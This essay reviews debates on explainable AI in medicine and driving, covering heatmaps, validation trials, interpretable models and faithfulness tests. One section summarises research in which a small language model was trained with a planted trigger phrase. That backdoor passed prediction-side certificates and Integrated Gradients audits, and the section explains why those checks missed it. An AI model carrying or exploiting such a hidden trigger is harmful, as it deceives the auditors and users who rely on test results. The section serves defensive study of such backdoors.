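In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) consider current explanation methods unlikely to win health workers' trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They would rather see developers validate models rigorously, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* gives a practical reason for the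 same caution. A substantial share of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared use black-box models, so requiring explanations would in practice mean adding post hoc methods to them.

### Where a heatmap points and why

Ghassemi and colleagues object that a heatmap shows which part of an input influenced the network, but not why. Readers have to supply the reason, and they will probably choose the one they would have used themselves. If a heatmap highlights the stretch of an ECG just before each R wave, a cardiologist will think of missing P waves, but the highlight could look the same if the network had responded to electrical noise or a slow drift in the voltage.

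*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* notes that in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder present from birth, a heatmap over the slurred start of the main spike does not prove that the software reached its answer through sound cardiac reasoning. X-rays pose a further problem because one region can support several diagnoses. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* points out that a patchy white area in the lung can indicate pneumonia but also many other things.

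*That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022) studied networks that match sentences from radiology reports to regions of an X-ray. It examined the networks' attention, which is the weight a network gives to each region as it computes. For one sentence, the attention map looked right, but it stayed much the same when the researchers swapped "right" and "left" in the sentence or used a sentence about an abnormality somewhere else. Unlike a post hoc attribution, attention is part of the network's own computation, but it can mislead a reader in the same way. The researchers found the problem by changing the input, and they could not have found it from the first map alone.

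Heatmaps can also mark the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heatmaps located abnormalities on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. However, a heatmap that misses the abnormality isn't necessarily wrong, because the network could have used something else.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help a clinician understand a system better, help her justify a decision, and make clinician and software more accurate together. The accuracy claim matters most here, and only trials can settle it. The objection from Ghassemi and colleagues also mostly doesn't apply when engineers use heatmaps to find leads that they then check some other way.

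### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works before they use it. His examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they have prescribed to stabilize mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

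His argument begins with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand because they know almost all of the causes that matter. People expect the same of doctors, but knowledge of disease is far less complete, so a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory that inspired it. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

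A plausible heatmap, like a plausible mechanism, makes a claim easier to believe without making it more likely to be true. London also doubts that clinicians' judgement is a safe standard for checking software. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they perform diagnostic and predictive tasks, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

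London's most interesting case is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than average. Hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their risk of death. The pattern still looked dangerous, and it led the researchers to prefer a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could read and correct. On London's reading, the network correctly predicted who would die under current care, and would be wrong only if someone used it to predict who would die without that care. He recommends stating which decision the data can support, validating the model for that decision, and forbidding other uses. That seems right, although someone had to notice the asthma pattern before anyone could ask which decision the data supported.

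He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because the missed diagnoses harm patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that preferring accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice. Clinicians may misuse or ignore a black box, so a less accurate system that they can interpret may sometimes leave patients healthier. Both sides could accept a trial that measures patient outcomes as the test.

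London asks for such trials. He wants regulators to approve software for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after tests on several datasets and a prospective comparison with standard care. He also wants audits to continue after release. The Copenhagen software for detecting cardiac arrest would have failed this standard, since it was accurate but did not significantly help dispatchers. Researchers learned this from the trial without having to explain any of the software's alerts.

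The comparison with drugs is weaker in one respect, because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's input depends on local equipment and practices. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a pneumonia-detection network that learned to recognize traces of an emergency-room X-ray machine, because pneumonia was much more common among the patients scanned there. This shortcut improved its results on the available data but would be useless at a clinic without that machine. Testing the network on data from a new hospital would reveal the drop in accuracy but not its cause.

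### Testing a detector for the road

Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box medical systems that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI in general. This distinction also matters for cars, because a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian leaves no chance to catch the mistake, whereas an AF alert leads to an appointment and often another ECG, where someone might catch it.

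In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car-parts maker Bosch set out what the safety argument for a car's perception network might contain. They start from the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the system is supposed to work. Developers list these conditions, including less obvious ones such as ageing sensors and small differences in how cameras are mounted, and check that the test data contain them in realistic proportions. Neighbouring video frames must not be split between the training and test data, because the test would then contain near-copies of the training examples.

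Willers and colleagues want targeted tests for known hazards, such as blur, bad exposure and smudges on the windscreen, and random field tests to find problems nobody has thought of. The score should also reflect danger. At 30 km/h, missing a pedestrian 500 metres away hardly matters, but standard metrics count it the same as missing one directly ahead. Missing the same person in several consecutive frames is serious, but a single missed frame may be harmless if tracking software fills the gap.

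Other protections work while the car is moving. When a detector reports low confidence, the car can rely more on another sensor, make an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. That assumption may not hold, since heavy rain might affect both. After release, the manufacturer collects unfamiliar scenes, retrains the network offline, tests the new version and sends it to the cars.

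Heatmaps play a small part in this scheme. Willers and colleagues say heatmaps can make a test result more informative but cannot support an analytical evaluation of safety, and that someone would first have to show that the heatmaps are trustworthy. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* similarly argues that in medicine, interpretability may support prospective validation but never replace it.

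Testing also has serious limits, as Willers and colleagues acknowledge. Networks tend to be overconfident, and common designs can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from anything in their training data. No test programme can cover every situation on an open road. If a detector passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. These results apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

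### Two models that pass the same tests

That last restriction is the basis of the strongest recent objection to relying on tests. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can have identical results in every test of their predictions and still behave very differently once conditions change.

Let $P$ be the distribution of cases that testers draw from, with inputs $X$, correct labels $Y$ and model outputs $f(X)$. A prediction-side certificate is any quantity that testers can compute from the joint distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $f(X)$. Examples include accuracy, calibration (whether events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time) and conformal coverage (the share of cases in which the model's proposed set of labels includes the correct one).

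The theorem also needs a measure of what a model is sensitive to. Take the absolute slope of the model's score with respect to each feature, average it over a set of reference inputs, and call the resulting list $\varphi_f$. Then $F(f)$ is the cosine similarity between $\varphi_f$ and a trusted reference list $\varphi_0$, so it equals 1 when the two have the same proportions. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, there are models $f$ and $f'$, a test distribution $P$ and a deployment distribution $P'$ such that:

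- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for $f$ and $f'$;
- $F(f) = 1$ but $F(f') \le 1 - \beta$;
- on $P'$, the accuracy of $f'$ is lower than that of $f$ by at least $\gamma$.

The proof constructs such a pair. It uses a feature $v$ that is zero in every case the testers could draw. In a heart monitor, $v$ might be interference from a charger, equal to 1 when present, if nobody ever made a test recording while the device was charging. The reliable model ignores $v$. The compromised one is a copy with a weight $W$ attached to it:

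$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W\,v$$

On every test recording $v = 0$, so the extra term vanishes and both models give exactly the same score. Any statistic computed from those scores must then agree as well, including statistics that nobody has invented yet. The slopes still differ, because the slope with respect to $v$ is 0 in one model and $W$ in the other. If the score is linear with weights $w$, and the reliable model supplies the reference, the similarity is

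$$F(f') = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert w \rVert^2 + W^2}}$$

which a large enough $W$ pushes as close to zero as one likes. Finally, let some wearers charge the device while it is recording. Their scores rise by $W$, and healthy people start to get alarms.

For example, suppose the reliable score is $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again the irregular rhythm and the missing P wave, and an alarm sounds above zero. A healthy wearer scores −4. With $W = 8$, the compromised model gives the same wearer −4 in the tests and +4 at the charger.

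Shakhovska and colleagues tested the construction on artificial data with 12 features and an added column of zeros. The compromised model had the same fitted weights as the reliable model, plus a weight of 8 on the added column. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824, coverage of 0.882 and a calibration error of 0.020, but $F$ was 1.00 for the reliable model and 0.19 for the compromised one. When the added column contained nonzero values, the reliable model's accuracy stayed at 0.82, while the compromised model's fell to 0.41.

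### What the theorem asks people to inspect

The theorem proves that such pairs exist but doesn't estimate how often a real network contains a dormant feature like $v$, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge. Such a feature is still a realistic possibility, since an attacker can plant a trigger in training data, and a sensor fault may never occur during testing.

A bigger limitation is that $F$ requires a reference profile that people already trust. The paper calls $F$ "fidelity", but it measures resemblance to that profile, not faithfulness. The gradient of the compromised model is perfectly faithful to the weight on $v$, and the problem is revealed only by comparison with a model that lacks the weight. If the reference profile had come from the pneumonia network itself, the profile would have included the X-ray machine from the start, and $F$ would have been 1. The check is therefore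 better suited to detecting changes in a model than to judging whether the first version was sound.

It also matters a great deal which explanation people inspect. With a baseline of $v = 0$, Integrated Gradients gives $v$ no attribution on a test recording, however large its weight, because $v$ does not differ from its baseline. A black pixel gets none against a black frame for the same reason. In the heart-monitor example, the methods give $v$ these scores on a test recording:

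| Method | Reliable model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $v = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $v = 1$ | 0 | −8 |
| Shapley values, gaps filled from test recordings | 0 | 0 |
| Setting $v$ to zero | 0 | 0 |

A doctor using Integrated Gradients with a typical baseline would see identical heatmaps from the two models until somebody charged the device. The plain gradient distinguishes the models here only because the example is linear. If the term were $8\max(0, 2v - 1)$ instead of $8v$, it would be flat until $v$ passed one half, so its slope would also be zero on every test recording, although a charger would still add the full 8 points. The formal version of the theorem avoids this problem by averaging slopes over reference inputs in which every feature varies.

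Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict which Telegram posts people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in the training posts. The phrase eventually fooled the model in about 99% of attempts, but coverage on clean posts stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 and so gave no sign of the trigger. An audit of clean posts with Integrated Gradients did not reveal it either, because those posts did not contain the phrase.

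The paper's test on a simpler linear model went better, but less well than the paper suggests. As the attack grew stronger, its success rate rose from 28% to 88%, coverage stayed near 0.90, and the distance between the model's attribution profile and the clean reference grew from 0.10 to 0.18. That distance is still below 0.20, the paper's limit for an acceptable explanation, so the model would have passed the explanation check even under the strongest attack.

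The theorem therefore supports giving auditors access to a model's weights and slopes, but it is no evidence that a heatmap beside each alert would protect the person reading it.

### How defenders of testing can reply

Defenders of testing can accept the proof and still dispute how much it limits testing. The theorem assumes that testers use only cases drawn from $P$, but they can also run other cases. If a tester sets $v$ to 1 for a healthy wearer, the compromised model raises an alarm, which even an investigator with a sealed copy could see. With 13 features, she can switch on each in turn. Finding a trigger in camera images is much harder, since it could be a particular sticker in a particular place, and nobody can try every pattern. Reading the weights may not help much there either, because no single weight in a deep network stands for the sticker.

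Wider test data also help when the feature is rare instead of absent. Shakhovska and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, in which the two models' test results differ only slightly. If one test recording in 1,000 comes from a charging device, for example, the models' accuracy can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. But a test set of 10,000 recordings would contain about ten from charging devices. If somebody had noted the charging status, a table of errors by condition would show false alarms for nearly all of those that came from healthy wearers. Willers and colleagues recommend breaking down errors this way.

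The theorem does not apply to monitoring after release, because monitoring observes $P'$. Shakhovska and colleagues accept this, and they built a monitor that needs no correct labels. They followed a model of Reddit posts from 2019 to 2023 as its error rate rose from 0.15 to 0.35. The monitor's readings rose in nearly the same order as the errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. For the Telegram posts, the correlation was only 0.60, and the reading stopped rising in March while errors kept growing until May. Each correlation is based on five time periods. The main text describes the monitor as a blend of input drift, explanation stability and uncertainty, but the supplementary table lists it as the model's average uncertainty about new inputs, which comes from predictions alone. If the table is right, these results support relying on testing and monitoring.

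The paper's results on ordinary drift support the same conclusion. Between January and May, the accuracy of a Telegram model trained on 2,400 posts fell from 0.84 to 0.65, while its explanation measure stayed at 0.18. The measure stayed the same because the model had not changed, but a coverage check detected that the posts had. The paper therefore recommends both kinds of certificate, within what it calls a competence envelope.

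Runtime monitoring still has to measure the right thing. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues combined two sources of information about Reddit posts, the text and data about the author and community, and then corrupted the text. Weighting each source by its confidence gave an error rate of 0.45, no better than a plain average, because confidence in the corrupted text stayed high. A car that weights its sensors by confidence could fail in the same way. Accounting for how far each source's inputs had drifted from normal cut the error rate to 0.31 without using explanations. It also raised the error rate slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25, when the text was intact.

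On a set of Ukrainian news posts, no weighting helped when the text failed because the remaining source was too weak to replace it. The paper recommends that a system in this position give no answer. A heart monitor can do that with little inconvenience by prompting the wearer to make another recording. A moving car cannot simply stop answering, so its designers need to provide and test a fallback, such as pulling over.

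## The case for models that can be read directly

Some researchers would rather replace the opaque network with an interpretable model, one whose computation a person can follow without a separate explanation method. Adding a heatmap to each alert or testing the network for longer would leave it in place.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for models that can be read directly. If a post hoc explanation matched a network's computation exactly, it could replace the network. An explanation simpler than the network must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which group her patient falls into.

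An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation of COMPAS can use race in their place.

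This argument works best against LIME, which fits an imitation model. A plain gradient uses no imitation model and measures the slope exactly, but it can still omit most of what a reader wants to know, as with the two zeros for the AF model with two signs. Rudin has a separate objection for this problem. She shows that one photograph's saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

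Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate than a black box, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. Many people accept black boxes because they believe in this trade-off. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin explains that when a dataset is limited, many different models usually come close to the best score. If this group (the "Rashomon set") is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. Shakhovska and colleagues also note that models with equal scores can differ inside, but they treat this as a danger. Rudin's argument is a good reason to look for an accurate model that people can read, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

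### Fifty-six graphs of pneumonia risk

Researchers found the asthma pattern that London discusses because one of their models was readable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that learned explicit rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They knew how to correct the network for asthma but could not find out what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression.

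Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from single features and from a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and each $f$ is a curve or a small heat map that a doctor can look at. A patient at average risk starts with log-odds near −2.2, or a probability of about 10%. Adding one point raises this to about 23%, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

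The readable model used 46 features and ten pairs of features. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model achieved most of that improvement.

It also contained the asthma pattern. A doctor can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. She cannot work out from the data how much to raise it, because the data reflect the extra care these patients received. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason, since both appeared to lower the risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule system had learned no rule about chest pain, so nobody had noticed the problem before.

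The 56 terms are the whole model, so a reviewer who reads them all has seen everything it can do, which isn't true of a batch of heatmaps. She may still overlook a harmful term that seems medically sensible, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the terms as causes. Larger models are also harder to read in full. Their second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, was as accurate as boosted trees but had 4,456 terms, and they discuss only the top six for each of three patients.

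### Readable models for wearable signals

Pneumonia records come with named features, whereas a wearable produces a long list of raw readings. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing*, designed a readable network for such signals, with Rudin as a co-author. It learns a set of kernels, which are short waveform templates one to three seconds long, and slides each along the signal:

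$$\text{quality}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_m w_m \max(0,\; x * k_m + b_m)\Big)$$

The term $x * k_m$ is the match between the signal and template $k_m$ at each moment, $w_m$ and $b_m$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The model adds up the templates' contributions before applying $\sigma$, so an engineer can print each template's contribution at any moment.

Chen and colleagues used the network to mark stretches of a pulse signal that movement had spoiled. The table shows the overlap with human annotations, where 1 is a perfect match.

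| Model | Parameters | Everyday activities | Treadmill running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-PPG (deep network) | 85,900 | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| Segade (deep network) | 2.3 million | 0.873 | 0.805 |
| 384 templates | 45,300 | 0.869 | 0.832 |
| 72 templates | 8,500 | 0.861 | 0.807 |
| 12 templates | 1,400 | 0.819 | 0.689 |

The largest version loses almost no performance, which supports Rudin's argument. Few people will study its 384 waveforms, though. Chen and colleagues say a person can inspect the 12-waveform version by eye, but it performs much worse on runners.

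For atrial fibrillation (AF), they report that a similar model matched a deep network on single-lead ECGs with less than 1% of its parameters. This model also uses the signal's power spectrum, which measures how much of the signal lies at each frequency, but the map of contributions over the ECG doesn't include the spectrum's contribution. They demonstrated the map on a different disorder, first-degree heart block, because it is defined by a single long interval. AF affects the rhythm of the whole recording, so a cardiologist would probably find its map harder to use.

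Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, report accuracy of up to 99.0% with no loss from interpretability. This doesn't settle the case for directly readable models, because the predictions come from ordinary opaque networks, which the paper marks as not interpretable in its own comparison. The "interpretable components" in the title are the pieces into which the method splits a recording afterwards.

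Each sensor's recording splits into different pieces. Heart rate splits into its average level compared with the training data average, and the changes from one beat interval to the next. Acceleration splits into an average, unusually large movements and the remaining activity. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, splits into a slow part and quick spikes, and skin temperature splits into an average, increases and decreases. The split has to be reversible, so that combining the pieces restores the original recording.

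The method then gives each of the $d$ pieces a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the recording as $x_w$, and feeds it to the unchanged network $M$. It searches for the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i + 25\,\max\big(0,\; |M(x_w) - M(x)| - 0.01\big)$$

The first term pushes every weight towards zero, and the second penalizes any change in the output above 0.01. The pieces whose weights stay above zero are the ones the network needed to produce its output. This is a post hoc explanation, like a heatmap, but "average heart rate" means more to a doctor than a coloured stretch of signal.

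Kuschel and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In the first, the models used 30 seconds of heart rate, skin conductance and temperature data to tell whether each of 14 people was lying on their back or doing stepping exercises. In the second, the models had to recognize seizures in 60-second recordings from 37 patients with epilepsy, who had 61 seizures between them.

| Model | Readable? | Lying or stepping | Seizure or not |
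|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network on the raw signals | No | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Simpler network on summary statistics | No | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Linear model on the average of each component | Yes | 81.1% | 63.6% |

The top row gives the accuracy of the ordinary networks. The bottom row shows the accuracy lost by using a readable model, which was 18 points on one task and 24 on the other. But the linear model was a weak competitor. It received only one average per component, so a minute with a single violent burst of shaking could look the same as a minute of mild fidgeting. Kuschel and colleagues did not try an additive model like Caruana's or templates like Chen's. Their results are good evidence that a crude readable model does badly on these signals, but much weaker evidence that a carefully built one would.

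The components did help with debugging. The seizure network gave some importance to average skin temperature, which is not a known sign of a seizure. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a confounder in the data, and mention that blankets may have covered some patients' wrists.

### Named concepts between the camera and the decision

Nobody can draw a useful risk curve for a single pixel. Designers of readable vision systems therefore choose the meaningful features themselves and train a network to detect them. In a concept bottleneck model, a first stage $g$ turns the image $x$ into scores for named concepts, and a second stage $f$ computes the decision from those scores alone:

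$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

The first stage is a deep network. The second is usually a linear model or a set of rules, simple enough to read.

Researchers often use BDD-OIA, a collection of road scenes, to study this design for driving. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that it has 16,000 training frames, each labelled with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives rules for the second stage. The car must stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. Otherwise, it can go forward if there is a green light, a clear road or moving traffic to follow.

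Engineers and reviewers can examine such a car in ways that heatmaps don't allow. If it fails to stop for a person, an engineer can look up the obstacle score for that frame. A low score means perception failed, and a high one means the fault is in the rules or later in the system. She can also overwrite the score and rerun the second stage to see whether the car would have stopped. She can set a separate limit on missed detections for each concept, and a reviewer can trace the rules like the code of a braking controller.

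Seeing a model's concepts does not automatically help people, though. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies in which 705 participants sorted emails or identified sparrows. Concept bottleneck models improved people's accuracy more than unexplained predictions did, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people changed the concept values. Those conditions could hold for an engineer at a desk, but not for a driver with seconds to react.

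### Concepts that do not match their names

All of these checks rely on the "pedestrian" score indicating pedestrians. If the developers train the network only to choose the right action, it doesn't have to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because both mean stop. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a small example with three concepts, in which a network can output "pedestrian" whenever there is either a pedestrian or a red light. It can also output "red light" in both cases and still make every decision correctly.

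The confusion becomes dangerous when the rules change. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite* includes an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Suppose that it must still stop for people:

| Scene | Correct action | Both reported as "pedestrian" | Both reported as "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, normal driving | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian, normal driving | Stop | Stop | Stop |
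| Red light, emergency | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian, emergency | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

Concept labels can be wrong too, so training on them as well as on actions may not solve the problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) found that BDD-OIA marks pedestrians as present only if they are the reason the car stopped. People crossing in front of a car waiting at a red light get no label. A network that matched these labels perfectly would report no pedestrians in that scene, and measuring its miss rate against the same labels would not reveal the error.

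Even with correct labels, a unit that predicts a concept may also encode other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose the pedestrian score is 0.95 for a person on a painted crossing and 0.90 for a person anywhere else. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the second stage can use the difference, making the decision depend on the crossing even though no concept mentions it. Overwriting the score with 1 also erases this hidden information, so the engineer's experiment may mislead her.

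Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra training term that penalizes information unrelated to the concept. Rounding the scores to yes or no also removes most of their capacity to carry such information. Training the two stages separately, as Bogani and colleagues did, has a similar effect, because a second stage that learns from the annotated concepts cannot learn to use anything else.

### The opaque network underneath

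An engineer can see that a concept model detected a pedestrian, but not why, because the detection still happens inside a deep network. To find out whether this first stage responded to the person or the crossing, the engineer still needs heatmaps and experiments.

Prototype networks try to make more of the process visible. Rudin's main example for images learns typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay, and classifies a new picture by its similarity to them. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the prototypes are part of the computation. However, *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the network compares latent features, the numbers that its inner layers produce, rather than the pictures themselves. A person can therefore see which two patches matched but may not know whether they matched because of a pedestrian's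 legs or the pavement.

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, build prototypes into an object detector. It learns one prototype $p_k$ for each class $k$ at each of several scales, and scores the feature vector $z$ at every location:

$$S_k = \sigma\big(\langle z, p_k \rangle + b_k\big)$$

The map of these scores over the image is the explanation, and it needs no extra passes through the network. The design did not reduce accuracy in the tests Xiang and colleagues report, where it improved a standard detection score by 4.7%, 1.6% and 4.8% over their baseline on three sets of dark, hazy or foggy scenes.

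It is less clear how much readability the design adds. These prototypes are lists of numbers rather than pictures. If $\langle z, p_k \rangle$ is an ordinary inner product, the formula is nearly the same as the last layer of a conventional detector, which multiplies features by learned weights, adds a constant and applies $\sigma$. PIEDet differs mainly in normalizing the prototypes and training them to stay distinct and to respond to objects. The map faithfully records the last step, but it cannot show how the pixels produced $z$, which is where a shortcut would most likely arise.

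Engineers can also search for concepts inside a network that was not designed to be readable. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) did this for end-to-end driving models, which go from sensor data to a planned path in one network. The models had learned correlations that did not reflect real causes, and these often affected their predictions. That supports Rudin's suspicion of opaque models, but the researchers found and reduced the fault without needing a new kind of model. They adjusted a model's behaviour without retraining it, which raised its driving score and replaced some risky paths with safer ones.

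Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, Jia and colleagues could have kept their ventilator network, because the readable alternative scored much lower in their published results. A maker of AF monitors would have a harder time justifying a deep network, since Chen and colleagues report that a much simpler model does as well. For a pedestrian detector, a regulator would first have to decide whether a readable last stage on top of an opaque network counts as interpretable. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which developers may sell a black box but must report the accuracy of the interpretable methods they tried. That rule seems easier to defend for now. It would produce comparisons that are still scarce for raw signals and camera images, though a developer who prefers the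 black box has little reason to work hard on the alternative.

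## Whether attributions show what the network used

Heatmaps attached to an opaque network are useful mainly to the extent that they are faithful. Faithfulness is difficult to test because engineers don't already know which parts of a recording their network used, which is largely why they need a heatmap.

Comparing a heatmap with regions that an expert marks measures how plausible the explanation looks to people, not whether it shows what the network used. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. A heatmap that marks the road is faithful to that network, but it scores worse when compared with a box drawn around the car. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, treat clinical validation and quantitative quality tests as separate requirements.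 They also found several health studies that presented explanations without assessing them.

### Deleting what the heatmap marks

Petsiuk and colleagues test a heatmap by changing the image and recording the network's output. Their deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first. If the heatmap is right, the output should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the output curve is a good result. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for networks that process brain recordings, adds a sensible control by also removing features at random. Removing the top-ranked features should do more damage.

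The small AF model from earlier, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, shows what these tests can miss. The patient again has a fully irregular rhythm and no P waves, and removing a sign means setting it to zero. Suppose that the model also receives skin temperature and ignores it. Three heatmaps might then rank the inputs as follows:

| Ranking, highest first | Score as inputs are deleted | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
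|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm, P wave, temperature | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Rhythm, temperature, P wave | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Temperature, rhythm, P wave | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

As before, removing one sign changes nothing, so an engineer who stopped after the first deletion would conclude that the rhythm matters no more than the temperature. Running the deletion test to the end identifies the best ranking but gives the other two the same score, even though only one of them puts an irrelevant input first. The insertion test distinguishes those two, but not the first ranking from the second.

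Images contain a lot of this redundancy. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region often does little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. They therefore delete pixels by setting them to a constant value. But the network was probably never trained on images with constant patches, so its output may fall because the input is strange rather than because important information is missing. The patches can also create false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier.

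A similar problem arises with ECGs. If software flattens one beat of a regular recording, it leaves a gap between beats twice as long as the others, which could raise the AF score.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists several choices that affect the result, including the size of the removed patches, the values that replace them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. Two teams could therefore test the same heatmap and grade it differently.

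### Attempts to repair the deletion test

One remedy is to train the network on images that have the same kind of gaps. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

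Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the retrained network is not the one being explained. If someone erases the irregular rhythm from every recording, a new atrial fibrillation detector can learn to use P waves and remain accurate. The test then shows that the data contain two interchangeable signs, but very little about the first detector.

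*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) presents ROAD (remove and debias), a procedure that keeps the original network rather than retraining it. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the image looks less artificial. It needs up to 99% less computation than retraining. Suwal and colleagues chose ROAD for their traffic-sign classifiers for these reasons.

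Rong and colleagues also wanted to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer. A heatmap that traces a pedestrian closely leaves a pedestrian-shaped hole. ROAD reduces this leak but doesn't seem to eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) took finished attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each score with the highest one nearby. Both changes improved the ROAD results in most comparisons, even though they don't use the network and so can't have added information about it.

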